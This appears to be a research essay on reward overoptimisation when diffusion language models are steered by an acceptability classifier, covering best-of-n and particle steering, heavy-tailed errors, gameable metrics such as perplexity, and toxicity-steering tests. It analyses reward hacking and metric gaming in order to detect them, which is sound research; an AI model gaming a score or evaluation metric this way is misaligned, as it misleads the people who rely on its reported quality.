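An acceptability score lies between 0 and 1, so the tilt can change the odds between two texts by a factor of at most e^λ, which is about 20 at λ = 3 and about 22,000 at λ = 10. This gives some protection against very unlikely strings that the classifier wrongly scores highly. If the base model writes a string with probability 10⁻³⁰, the tilt at λ = 10 can raise that to no more than about 10⁻²⁶, which is still too low for the string to appear in practice. The bound also weakens the tilt among texts that already score well. Between a text at 0.90 and one at 1.00, the factor at λ = 10 is only 2.7. The tilt mainly separates failing texts from passing ones, although in the worked example the weak preference among high-scoring texts was enough to undo the gain.

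Unlike tilting, best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, as Gui and colleagues' formula implies. Suppose the three best of eight drafts score 0.998, 0.997 and 0.989. Best-of-n always returns the first, just as it would if the others had scored 0.10. A tilt at λ = 10 would favor the 0.998 draft over the 0.989 draft by a factor of only 1.09. Near saturation, best-of-n therefore chooses between drafts based on differences in the third decimal place, and there is no obvious reason for a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels to be that precise. Particle steering has the same weakness when it ends by returning the highest-scoring particle.

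How often this happens depends on the base model. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes the upper tail of a bounded reward by how many texts score close to the maximum. If the model is fluent, many texts may score near 1, and tiny differences in score then determine which one is selected. A handful of drafts from a weak model like MDLM probably includes few near-perfect scores, so the choice is more often between broken and readable text.

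A designer can also use the logarithm of the probability as the reward. Write c(x) for the acceptability score. With r(x) = log c(x), the tilt exp(λ r(x)) becomes c(x)^λ, and at λ = 1 the target is

p*(x) = p(x) c(x) / Z.

This is Bayes' rule. If the classifier is calibrated, meaning that 90% of the texts it scores at 0.9 really are acceptable, then p* is exactly the base model's distribution given that the text is acceptable. Showing each draft to a reader and discarding those the reader rejects would produce the same distribution. A larger λ gives the classifier's score too much weight. At λ = 10, the target is the distribution of texts that would pass ten independent readers, although the classifier supplied only one piece of evidence. A text with c = 0.99 passes ten such readers 90% of the time, and one with c = 0.90 only 35% of the time, although either would most likely satisfy a single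 reader.

The two rewards behave almost identically when c is close to 1, because log c is then close to c − 1, but they differ when c is small. At λ = 10, the plain probability favours a text scoring 0.9 over one scoring 0.3 by a factor of about 400, and the logarithm by a factor of about 59,000. With the logarithm as reward, the mean quality of the four kinds of text in the worked example falls from 0.64 at λ = 1 to 0.58 at λ = 10. Taking logarithms gives λ = 1 a clear meaning, but it does not correct the classifier's ranking of fluent texts.

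### How far best-of-n moves from the base model

Researchers often plot quality against KL divergence instead of n, so that they can compare different samplers. For best-of-n the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

If the base model's ranks u are uniform between 0 and 1, the highest-ranked of n samples has density n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence from the base model is the average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹) = log n + (n−1) log u over these winners. Their average log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n. This is 0.64 nats at n = 4, 1.20 at n = 8 and 3.17 at n = 64. For large n, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats.

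Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula gives an upper bound on the divergence, not the exact value, as many papers had claimed. Their counterexample is a model with two equally probable outputs, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. However large n is, the sampler can at best return the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the n drafts almost never include the same text twice. If no two texts have the same reward and no text has probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ. Passages of fifty tokens usually meet this condition. The worked example does not, because all texts of a kind have the same reward, and its true divergence at n = 64 is 2.29 nats instead of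 3.17.

Best-of-n also cannot make any text more than n times as probable as before, because a text can be selected only if it is among the n drafts. For n = 20, this limit is much tighter than the factor of 22,000 allowed by a tilt at λ = 10. A small n ranks the drafts crudely, but it cannot reach far into the base model's rare output.

### One peak or several?

If quality first rises and then falls, a practitioner would like to know that there is only one peak to look for. Khalaf and colleagues offer a theorem to this effect. Let θ be the strength of the sampler, and let p_θ(u) be the density of the returned text's score rank u. The theorem has three conditions:

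- For any two settings, the ratio of the stronger setting's density to the weaker one's increases with u. In other words, a stronger setting shifts probability towards higher scores along the whole range.
- The relative rate at which the density changes with θ, ∂ log p_θ(u)/∂θ, is continuous and increasing in u.
- The true reward is non-negative and bounded.

Khalaf and colleagues' "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" theorem shows that, under its conditions, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one interior turning point. This allows four shapes: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall (reward hacking), and a fall followed by a rise, which they call reward grokking. Best-of-n meets the conditions on the sampler, since the density ratio for n₂ > n₁ is (n₂/n₁) u^(n₂−n₁) and the derivative of the log density with respect to n is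 1/n + log u. Despite its name, the theorem does not imply that quality must eventually fall.

The theorem as printed is also too strong, and the four kinds of text are a counterexample. Mean quality peaks at 0.64 near λ = 3.5, falls to a minimum of 0.37 near λ = 57, and then rises towards 0.40 as the bland texts displace even the ones that fool the classifier. Mean quality therefore has two turning points, although the tilted distribution satisfies every condition of the theorem. The error is in the proof, which applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with θ.

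Gui and colleagues prove a version for best-of-n that supplies the missing condition. Mean quality as a function of n, V(n), cannot have more turning points than quality as a function of score rank, Q(u). If Q(u) has a single peak, V(n) has at most one, and it is safe to stop at the first n where an extra draft no longer helps. In the worked example, quality turns twice, running 0.5, 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 from the lowest-scoring kind of text to the highest. Real rankings may well have several turns. Even if every prompt has one peak, an average over easy prompts that peak early and hard prompts that peak late can have more than one. Multiple peaks matter for methods such as Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune, which search for a single best setting.

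### Heavy tails

The outcome in the limit of very strong selection depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t, as with wealth or stock-market losses. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*, as with a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how this difference affects fine-tuning by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Part of the mathematics also applies to samplers, because this kind of fine-tuning and the tilted distribution share the objective J.

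Their central result is that, if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, other distributions can have an arbitrarily high mean reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. The construction raises the total probability of all texts with a reward above t to c/t, for some fixed c, and barely changes the rest of the distribution. The mean reward then rises by at least about c, because these texts contribute more than t × c/t = c to it. The KL divergence is about (c/t) log(1/P(r > t)) nats, which goes to zero as t grows if the tail is heavy.

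If c = 10 and t = 1,000, texts with a reward above 1,000 make up 1% of the output. If the base model exceeds t with probability t⁻³, a heavy tail, the divergence is about 0.15 nats. If it does so with probability e⁻ᵗ, a light tail, the divergence is nearly 10 nats. In the heavy-tailed case, the model writes as it did before 99% of the time. If error alone produces the extreme rewards, the average quality of its text stays close to the base model's while the average reward becomes much higher. The KL penalty is meant to prevent this, but it barely increases.

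If error and quality are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises expected quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for keeping only texts whose reward exceeds a threshold, which is closer to what a sampler does. Under slightly stronger conditions, as the threshold rises, the mean quality of the kept texts returns to the base average if the independent error is heavy-tailed and grows without limit if it is light-tailed.

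Acceptability scores cannot exceed 1, so their distribution cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophe they describe. For a score between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the mean to √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.01 nats can raise the mean acceptability score by at most about 0.07. But the reassuring result for light tails does not carry over either. It requires that quality have no upper limit and that the error be independent of quality, and a bounded score guarantees neither. In the worked example, quality falls even though the score is bounded.

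Bounding the acceptability score c between 0 and 1 protects best-of-n less than it seems to. Best-of-n depends only on how the drafts rank, and c ranks them in the same order as its log-odds, log(c/(1−c)), which range from minus infinity to plus infinity. Errors on the log-odds scale may have any kind of tail, and converting the log-odds to a score between 0 and 1 doesn't change which draft wins.

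Gui and colleagues work out the limits for this case, with bounded quality and independent errors on an unbounded scale. As n grows, mean quality approaches the best possible value if the errors follow a bell curve, levels off somewhere between the average and the best if they have exponential tails, and returns to the base average if their tails follow a power law. An extreme score can come from a very good text or a very large error. Under a bell curve, an error of 101 is vastly less probable than an error of 100, so an extreme score is far more likely to come from a better text that needs one unit less of error. Under a power law, the two errors are nearly equally probable, so the score is almost no evidence of quality.

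Best-of-n reaches extreme scores slowly. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of tails that includes some heavy ones, the reward grows no faster than a power of log n. Best-of-n therefore cannot produce the severe form of the catastrophe, a huge reward at almost no divergence. This limits how high the score can go, but it does not ensure that the text stays good.

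### Errors that depend on quality

To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model trained on preferences, to score 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The rewards roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme rewards. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with a typical 0.33, but the chat model's log-probability for it was about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13 nats and raise the mean reward by only about 0.02.

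If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, there should be no overoptimisation, yet other researchers had already measured it with rewards of this general kind. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. That seems right, and even a surprisingly weak dependence can cause overoptimisation.

They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality. Quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Texts with a quality between −1 and 1 have a bell-curve error with standard deviation 2, and all others have no error at all. The classifier is thus perfectly accurate about excellent and terrible texts and merely noisy about middling ones. Now keep only the texts that score above a threshold. At a threshold of 1, their mean quality is about 0.74. At a threshold of 4 it is about 0.32, because a middling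 text with a lucky error is several hundred times more common there than a text that deserves its score. (Kwa and colleagues state that mean quality tends to 0 as the threshold rises further. By direct calculation it tends to 1, which is still a poor return when texts of unlimited quality exist.)

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe the same effect as a race between right and wrong answers. Let the scores of right answers follow a bell curve with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers one with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of n scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers the wider spread, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

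n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If right answers' scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, n* is about 7. Reducing the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.25 raises n* to about 3,000. With the original 1.5, a right answer outscores a wrong one in 71% of random pairs, so best-of-2 improves on a single draft, but as n grows, best-of-n almost always selects a wrong answer. Pairwise comparisons therefore predict the result at n = 2 but not at large n, where it depends on the spread of the scores. Gui and colleagues found the same in simulations where the error was widest for the worst texts. Best-of-n could do worse than random selection, and one failing score still ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

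### What real text may not satisfy

The error in an acceptability score is unlikely to be independent of quality. The score is probably too low for long, informative sentences, and its error may also vary more for some kinds of text than others. Scores for broken or repetitive passages, which CoLA lacks, could easily be more erratic than scores for ordinary prose. With errors like these, bad texts win at large n. CoLA accuracy figures can't show whether this happens, because they average over linguists' examples, not over a language model's highest-scoring samples.

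The formulas for best-of-n also assume independent drafts with fixed scores. In particle steering, the surviving texts often share a recent ancestor, and most of the scores are provisional. The best of 64 particles is therefore not the same as the best of 64 separate drafts, and its divergence from the base model need not follow log n − (n−1)/n.

Results about tails describe what happens as the number of samples, n, or the score threshold goes to infinity. At n = 4 or n = 8, the most extreme texts hardly ever appear, so it makes little difference whether the classifier's errors are heavy-tailed. The outcome depends mostly on whether the classifier ranks the better texts higher among the high-scoring texts that the base model ordinarily produces.

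## How can one tell that the text got worse while the score rose?

The steering classifier's own score can't show whether the text got worse. As λ or n grows, the mean score rises whatever happens to quality, so a rise shows only that the sampler works. The same classifier can be a fair metric in other settings. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) lists the RoBERTa CoLA classifier among its automatic metrics, next to perplexity, token variety and repetition. Once a sampler selects by that score, an experimenter needs other evidence, but all the usual kinds can make bad text look good.

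### Perplexity under another model

Most experiments on diffusion models report the perplexity of the finished text under a separate language model, usually a version of GPT-2. Garbled text, the most common fault of weak generators, has high perplexity, so the measure detects it well, but the measure is much less reliable when perplexity is low.

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, asked crowdworkers to rate 100 texts that ranged from very improbable to very probable under GPT-2. Ratings rose with probability up to a log-probability of about −58, which is a perplexity of about 7 at the thirty-token length used in their main experiment, and then fell. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons, a football team, a sensible continuation had a log-probability of −74 (perplexity about 12), while one that mostly copied the prompt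 had −14 (perplexity about 1.6). They call the drop in quality at high probability the likelihood trap, and credit Holtzman and colleagues (2019) with observing that the most probable continuations degenerate into extreme repetition.

*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses a biased coin to show why the most probable text is odd. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of a hundred flips is all heads, but seeing it would be very surprising because a hundred flips nearly always include about forty tails. Text made by always choosing the most likely word is like that run of heads. A companion paper, *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022), tested the idea on stories and summaries rated by people. Highly rated texts had a log-probability close to the average for the model's own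 random samples, while poorly rated ones tended to be much more probable. More recent ratings in *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) fit this account. Text from beam search, a method that looks for highly probable text, has a mean rating of 2.00 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for human text.

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, trace the problem to the formula. Let G be the distribution of generated texts, each L tokens long, and R the scoring model. Then

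L × log(perplexity) = H(G) + KL(G‖R),

where H(G) is the entropy of the generator, a measure of how varied its output is. Perplexity falls if the texts become more like R's, but it also falls if they become more like each other. The lowest possible value belongs to a generator that prints R's single most probable text every time.

To show that text can have low perplexity without being good, Franca and Tong wrote a program that repeatedly prints the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, beginning ", the. to of and a in". The output's perplexity under GPT-2 Large was 19.6, compared with 17.1 for real web pages and 110.5 for MDLM. The passages were 1,024 tokens long, so GPT-2 could presumably predict the second round of the list from the first. A fifty-token passage has less room for such repetition, though Zhang's example shows that thirty tokens are enough to copy a prompt.

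For a model as weak as MDLM, a moderate drop in perplexity probably means the text is less garbled, but a drop below the perplexity of human text is a warning that the text may have got worse.

### Counting variety

Repetition lowers perplexity, so researchers often report a measure of variety as well. The distinct-n score is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number. "The soup was good", written three times, has 4 different words out of 12 and 4 different pairs out of 11, so its low scores reveal the repetition. Unigram entropy, which measures how evenly a text spreads its tokens over the vocabulary, also falls when a text keeps reusing a few words.

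Garbled text can also be varied. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, 91% of the word pairs in unsteered MDLM text were distinct, compared with 89% for GPT-2 Medium, although MDLM's perplexity was six times as high. A fall in the share of distinct word pairs can therefore mean that the text is improving. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) argues that the sensible target is the range found in human text, because too much variety comes with nonsense and too little with repetition.

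Perplexity and the share of distinct bigrams are more useful together. When Singhal and colleagues steered the diffusion model SSD-LM by the perplexity of its text under GPT-2, perplexity under the larger GPT-2 XL fell from 23.2 to 11.0, below the 14.1 of GPT-2 Medium's own text. The share of distinct bigrams also fell, from 83% to 73%, so some of the apparent gain in fluency may just be repetition.

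Perplexity and entropy can fail badly even when used together. In *Open CDLM*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced 512 real web passages, which had a perplexity of 15.14 and a mean entropy of 5.443 nats, with 512 copies of one carefully chosen passage. Both measures improved, perplexity to 6.43 and entropy to 5.735. In another test, they combined 205 repetitive texts with 307 that jumped between unrelated subjects. The first group had too little variety and the second too much, so the average entropy was almost exactly that of real text, and perplexity was 25% better.

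*Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) proves that this weakness is general. For any two scores that grade texts one at a time, a generator that produces only two different texts can achieve the best possible trade-off. If each text is plotted as a point whose coordinates are its two scores, a generator's average is a weighted average of these points. The best trade-offs lie on the edge of the region the points span, and each stretch of that edge joins two points. With a third score, three texts would be enough. Someone who asks for a single story won't notice the sameness, but a company that publishes thousands of product descriptions will.

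### Comparing whole collections

MAUVE compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human texts. It uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, sorts the texts into clusters, and checks whether the two collections fall into the clusters in similar proportions. A value near 1 means that they do. In Franca and Tong's tests, the program that prints common tokens had a MAUVE score of 0.004, despite doing very well on perplexity. They also found that CoBit-M, the trained diffusion model with the best perplexity, had one of the worst MAUVE scores, 0.307, because its outputs were so alike.

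The result depends on which language model turns texts into numbers. Changing the model moved one generator from second place to ninth. Measures of this type can also overlook rare faults. With the alternative that Jiang and colleagues propose, a collection with 1% bad texts has a discrepancy only one ten-thousandth as large as a collection with all bad texts.

A steered sampler that rejects bad drafts may produce text less like a human collection because that collection contains bad writing, so a lower MAUVE score need not mean worse text. There is also no ready-made set of human continuations for prompts like "Once upon a time", so an experimenter would have to collect a few hundred.

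### A second classifier

A held-out classifier measures the same attribute as the steering classifier but plays no part in selection. Singhal and colleagues used one to check their toxicity experiments. If the second classifier makes different mistakes, texts that merely exploit the first should not score well on it. The check's usefulness therefore depends on how much the two classifiers' mistakes differ.

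Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each copy by fine-tuning it on the same human judgments with further seeds. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. One reward model then chose the best of up to 64 summaries, and the others scored its choice. Those built on the same copy of T5 scored it higher than those built on other copies, and larger models did not close this gap. Reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed thus shared many of their errors. Some errors were common to all the reward models, such as giving a high score to a long-winded reply that did not answer the question.

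The same presumably applies to CoLA classifiers. Two RoBERTa classifiers fine-tuned with different seeds are nearly the same classifier. One built on BERT is more independent, but it learns from the same sentences, so both models would probably accept a grammatical sentence about whales crossing a shallow lake by train. A second CoLA classifier can therefore reveal quirks of the first, but not faults in the text that the labels don't cover.

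Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that agreement among classifiers can never rule out a shared error. Each classifier's score is the sum of the text's quality, an error common to all the classifiers, and an error of its own. If a text's quality were 0.3 lower and the common error 0.3 higher, every score would be the same, so no statistic computed from the scores can distinguish the two cases. Adding more classifiers helps little when their errors are alike. If the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.6, the average of five classifiers is only as accurate as the average of 1.5 independent ones.

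Their remedy is outside evidence, ideally from two different kinds of source, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. A single outside judge is not enough to measure the shared error, because the judge's random mistakes can't be distinguished from it.

A fall in the held-out score is a better sign that the text got worse than a widening gap between that score and the steering score. A gap shows that the steering score exaggerates the gain, but independent noise also widens it, even while quality rises. Researchers still often treat a widening gap as a sign of gaming. *SAGA* (2026), which fine-tunes models for Nordic languages, sets a limit of 0.20 on the gap between its reward and an independent parser.

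### Readers and language-model judges

Human readers can notice absurdity, irrelevance and dullness even when nobody has built a detector for them, but human readers are slow and expensive. Zhang and colleagues compared twenty ways of sampling from GPT-2 by collecting more than 38,000 ratings from 146 crowdworkers.

Smaller studies are less precise. Franca and Tong had nine people compare 35-word openings from twelve generators and from real web pages, which produced 300 usable comparisons, or about 46 per source. Real text ranked third, behind two diffusion models. That ranking could easily be due to chance, and 35 words leave little room for incoherence to show. Readers who see one pair at a time also cannot tell whether a generator keeps producing the same thing.

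Language models can do the same comparisons far more cheaply, but their reliability varies. Franca and Tong tried four as judges. Nemotron 3 Ultra's rankings had a correlation of 0.67 with the human readers' rankings, and three of the four judges placed every nonsense program below every trained model. MiniMax-M3 declared so many ties that its ratings had almost no relation to the human ones, and it rated random draws from 64 common tokens above the generator that people liked best. Nemotron overrated CoBit-M, the repetitive model, ranking it third among the trained generators, while people ranked it ninth.

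Some judge biases can be reduced with standard precautions. A judge may favour whichever text comes first, so Eisenstein and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and sampled eight verdicts per order. A bias toward long answers matters less when every continuation has fifty tokens, but in other tasks the experimenter has to match lengths or report them. Judges may also prefer text from their own model family, which Afrin and Shihab give as a reason not to assume that a separate judge is independent.

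It helps to rate different qualities separately, because an overall preference doesn't show which of them changed. In a check on *SAGA*, Claude Fable 5 compared 25 pairs of Icelandic continuations and preferred the fine-tuned model's in 19. The average grammar mark it gave barely changed, from 4.28 to 4.32, but the fluency mark rose from 2.60 to 3.44.

### Designing the test

A test for overoptimisation should change only how strongly sampling favours a high score, keeping the base model, prompts, text length and number of denoising steps fixed. The number of steps matters even without a classifier. Franca and Tong found that adding steps lowered the perplexity of two diffusion models while their text drifted away from real text.

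The experimenter then raises n or λ in stages, beginning with no steering. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) warns that comparing generators at a single setting can mislead, and here a single setting could fall on either side of a peak. With best-of-n, one batch of drafts is enough for the whole curve. Draw N drafts for a prompt and rank them by score from 1 (lowest) to N. In a random subset of n drafts, the one with rank i wins with probability

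C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. An average of the quality ratings with these weights estimates quality at every n up to N. At n = N the estimate rests on one draft per batch, so it needs many batches.

Each stage is evaluated with the steering score, at least one independent measure, and ratings from readers who do not know which setting produced which text. Best-of-n results can be plotted against n or the KL bound; for particle steering, λ or the number of particles is a safer horizontal axis. Afrin and Shihab caution, from an audit of best-of-4 selection, that a judge can agree well with people overall, because some prompts produce better answers than others, and still choose poorly between answers to the same prompt. Comparisons should therefore be between texts generated from the same prompt.

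If the steering score rises throughout, the results can be read as follows:

| Independent quality as pressure increases | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| rises, then falls | reward hacking beyond the peak |
| falls from the first step | reward hacking at every strength tested |
| stays flat | no improvement, only a higher score |
| rises, then levels off | a real gain, after which more pressure wastes computation |
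| rises throughout | a real gain over the range tested |

The measures will sometimes conflict. For example, perplexity may improve while variety falls and readers notice no difference. The readers' judgment should then decide whether the text got worse, and the other measures help explain that judgment.

A measured fall in quality also has to be larger than its margin of error. If readers compare texts from the apparent peak with texts from the strongest setting, 300 comparisons give a 95% margin of about 6 percentage points on the share that either side wins, and reducing it to 2.5 points takes about 1,500. The comparison should use a fresh set of ratings rather than the ones used to find the peak, because the setting that looks best in a noisy curve was probably rated too high partly by chance.

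## What happened when samplers were driven by a grammaticality score?

The fullest evidence comes from the experiments with which Singhal and colleagues introduced Feynman-Kac steering. They used the acceptability score as a reward for two diffusion models and also measured perplexity and word variety, which this reward does not target. Later experiments reached much higher scores but measured little else.

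### Steering two weak models

The two models were MDLM and SSD-LM. SSD-LM has 355 million parameters, about twice as many as MDLM. It starts with a random number for every word at every position, rather than with blanks, and adjusts the numbers over 500 steps until each position settles on a word. Each model wrote 20 continuations of 50 tokens for each of 15 short prompts, or 300 texts per run, and the published figures are averages over three runs. Steering used four particles, 50 rounds of resampling and λ = 10.

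In separate runs, Singhal and colleagues rewarded low perplexity instead, under either GPT-2 or a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, using counts of three-word sequences in a large corpus. They then measured the perplexity of all the finished texts with GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. GPT-2 Medium, which is the same size as SSD-LM, is a benchmark. The last column gives the percentage of word pairs that are distinct.

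| Generator | Reward | Perplexity | Acceptability | Distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | none | 14.1 | 87.6 | 89 |
| SSD-LM | none | 23.2 | 68.3 | 83 |
| SSD-LM, 5,000 steps | none | 18.8 | 76.6 | 81 |
| SSD-LM | GPT-2 perplexity | 11.0 | 80.0 | 73 |
| SSD-LM | acceptability | 17.4 | 95.7 | 80 |
| MDLM | none | 85.3 | 28.9 | 91 |
| MDLM | GPT-2 perplexity | 49.0 | 39.8 | 86 |
| MDLM | trigram perplexity | 40.3 | 37.0 | 87 |
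| MDLM | acceptability | 73.6 | 69.8 | 88 |

Each reward mainly improved the metric it targeted. Steering MDLM by acceptability more than doubled its acceptability score but lowered its perplexity by only 14%. Steering it by GPT-2 perplexity lowered perplexity by 43% but raised acceptability by only 11 points. Which reward looks better therefore depends on the metric, and neither metric establishes which texts a reader would prefer.

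Without steering, GPT-2 Medium scores better than SSD-LM on both acceptability and perplexity. With the acceptability reward, SSD-LM overtakes GPT-2 Medium on acceptability, 95.7 to 87.6, but its perplexity is still worse, 17.4 to 14.1. The difference in fluency may be larger than these perplexities suggest, because Singhal and colleagues restricted SSD-LM to its most likely words, which lowers perplexity, and restricted GPT-2 Medium much less. The acceptability scores therefore don't show that a steered SSD-LM writes better than GPT-2 Medium.

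The results show no sign of overoptimisation. The acceptability reward lowered the perplexity of both models, and the share of distinct word pairs fell by only three points in each. This is expected while garbled text is the main fault, since removing it improves both measures. SSD-LM also did better on both measures with the acceptability reward than with ten times as many steps and no reward.

All the text experiments used λ = 10, and the acceptability runs used four particles. This range of optimization pressure is too small to show whether text quality peaks and then falls as the pressure increases. Perplexity also detects bland or irrelevant text poorly, and nobody asked readers to judge the results.

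### Does best-of-n only filter out bad drafts?

Singhal and colleagues also ran best-of-4 and best-of-8 with the same reward. In the simplest account, best-of-n works like a filter. Each draft passes or fails, and the sampler returns a passing draft whenever there is one. We can roughly test this account with the acceptability figures if we read them as the percentage of texts that the classifier labels acceptable, which is how Dang and colleagues define theirs.

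If 28.9% of MDLM's drafts pass, four independent drafts all fail with probability 0.711⁴ = 0.26, so best-of-4 should return a passing text 74% of the time, but the measured rate is 59.4%. For best-of-8, the predicted rate is 93% and the measured rate is 73.1%. SSD-LM falls short by less, with a measured rate of 93.8% for best-of-4 against a predicted 99%.

One possible reason is that some prompts are harder than others. Extra drafts are wasted on prompts where nearly every draft fails or where the first would have passed. The variation in pass rate between prompts can be modeled with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with a mean of 28.9%. With its spread set to match the 59.4% at n = 4, the model predicts 72.8% at n = 8, almost exactly what Singhal and colleagues measured. The same procedure predicts 97.9% for SSD-LM, fairly close to the measured 97.2%.

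However, the fit may be a coincidence. The same beta distribution predicts about 83% for best-of-16, but when Dang and colleagues reran best-of-n on MDLM with adapted code and the same number and length of texts, best-of-4 reached 71.3% and best-of-16 reached 96.9%. These figures are close to the 74% and nearly 100% predicted for independent drafts with equal pass rates, so some detail of the original run may explain the shortfall. For example, MDLM generates blocks of 1,024 tokens, and Singhal and colleagues kept the first fifty. If the classifier sometimes scored a different portion of the text from the one they evaluated, it would have picked the wrong draft more often.

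The filter account can also be tested on perplexity. If passing drafts have one average perplexity and failing drafts another, the perplexity of the output depends only on the share of returned texts that pass. For MDLM, the unsteered and best-of-8 figures imply averages of about 58 for passing drafts and 96 for failing ones. These averages predict a perplexity of 73.5 for best-of-4, compared with a measured 71.4. For SSD-LM, the same calculation gives averages of about 18 and 34 and predicts 19.0 for best-of-4, compared with a measured 19.2. The calculation is crude because it treats the published perplexities as simple averages over texts and ignores differences among passing drafts. Still, it supports the idea that best-of-n, at this selection pressure, mostly changes the proportion of passing texts.

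If so, the possible gains are limited. Even if every returned MDLM text passed, for an acceptability score of 100, the perplexity under GPT-2 XL would be about 58, four times that of text from GPT-2 Medium.

Particle steering gave a higher acceptability score than best-of-n with the same number of particles, 69.8 to 59.4 for MDLM. Best-of-8 scored higher than four-particle steering on both models, at 73.1 for MDLM and 97.2 for SSD-LM. But particle steering uses the classifier far more often than the number of particles suggests. For MDLM, each provisional reward averages the scores of four ways of filling in the blanks, so four particles and 50 rounds require about 800 scorings per returned text, compared with eight for best-of-8. More scorings give a sampler more chances to exploit the classifier's errors, but perplexity was not consistently worse. With particle steering, it was about four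 points worse than predicted from the filter on MDLM and about one point better on SSD-LM.

### A second opinion on toxicity

None of these runs used a second acceptability classifier. Singhal and colleagues did use a held-out classifier when they steered the same models towards toxic text, which developers do to find out what a model might produce before release. The steering classifier was a RoBERTa model, and the held-out one was a multilingual model trained on different data. The table shows the percentage of MDLM texts that each classifier labelled toxic.

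| Sampler | Steering classifier | Held-out classifier |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| best-of-8 | 3.7 | 10.8 |
| 4 particles | 23.0 | 29.0 |
| 4 particles, better provisional rewards | 37.0 | 40.2 |
| 8 particles | 53.4 | 48.3 |
| 8 particles, better provisional rewards | 64.7 | 51.7 |

"Better provisional rewards" means that the sampler judged each unfinished text from 16 ways of completing it instead of four.

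The held-out classifier starts out labelling more texts toxic than the steering classifier, but by the last row it labels 13 points fewer. From no steering to four particles, the held-out score rises about 1.2 points for each point the steering score rises. Over the next three rows, this falls to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, so a growing part of the apparent gain is specific to the steering classifier. But the held-out score never falls, so the text probably did keep getting more toxic, though by less than the steering score suggests. SSD-LM's scores did not rise as high, and at its highest setting without gradients the two classifiers almost agreed, at 39.0% and 38.0%.

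The perplexity of MDLM's text barely fell, from 85.3 without steering to 82.9 in the last row. Steering made the text toxic but left it garbled. By comparison, the acceptability reward improves fluency a little, though it improves the acceptability score much more.

SSD-LM's unfinished text consists of numbers, so it can also be steered by gradient guidance, which changes those numbers directly in the direction that raises the classifier's output. Gradient guidance made 22.3% of the texts toxic according to the steering classifier, but it raised perplexity from 23.2 to 40.3. Steering with eight particles made 25.0% toxic with a perplexity of 23.9. Selecting among the model's own proposals therefore damaged fluency far less than altering them did. This fits the argument that a sampler rarely reaches text the base model would not have written anyway.

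### Near-perfect scores

Dang and colleagues tested larger numbers of particles on MDLM, again with 300 texts of up to 50 tokens and three random seeds. They compared best-of-n, particle steering and their own method, particle Gibbs. They also tried two changes to the samplers. One fills the blanks in unfinished texts with highly probable tokens, instead of random draws, before the classifier scores them. The other, remasking, lets the model blank out and rewrite tokens it has already chosen. The table gives the percentage of texts that the CoLA classifier labelled acceptable.

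| Sampler | 4 particles | 16 particles | 64 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| best-of-n | 71.3 | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| particle steering | 48.4 | 76.2 | 83.1 |
| particle steering with both changes | 91.7 | 97.8 | 97.5 |
| particle Gibbs | 29.8 | 80.0 | 89.4 |
| particle Gibbs with both changes | 77.3 | 97.3 | 99.1 |

With four particles, plain particle Gibbs scored no better than the 28.9 that Singhal and colleagues measured without steering. The reference trajectory is one of the four particles, and the program ran only one iteration. Dang and colleagues say they left out further iterations because scores on these tasks were already close to 100%.

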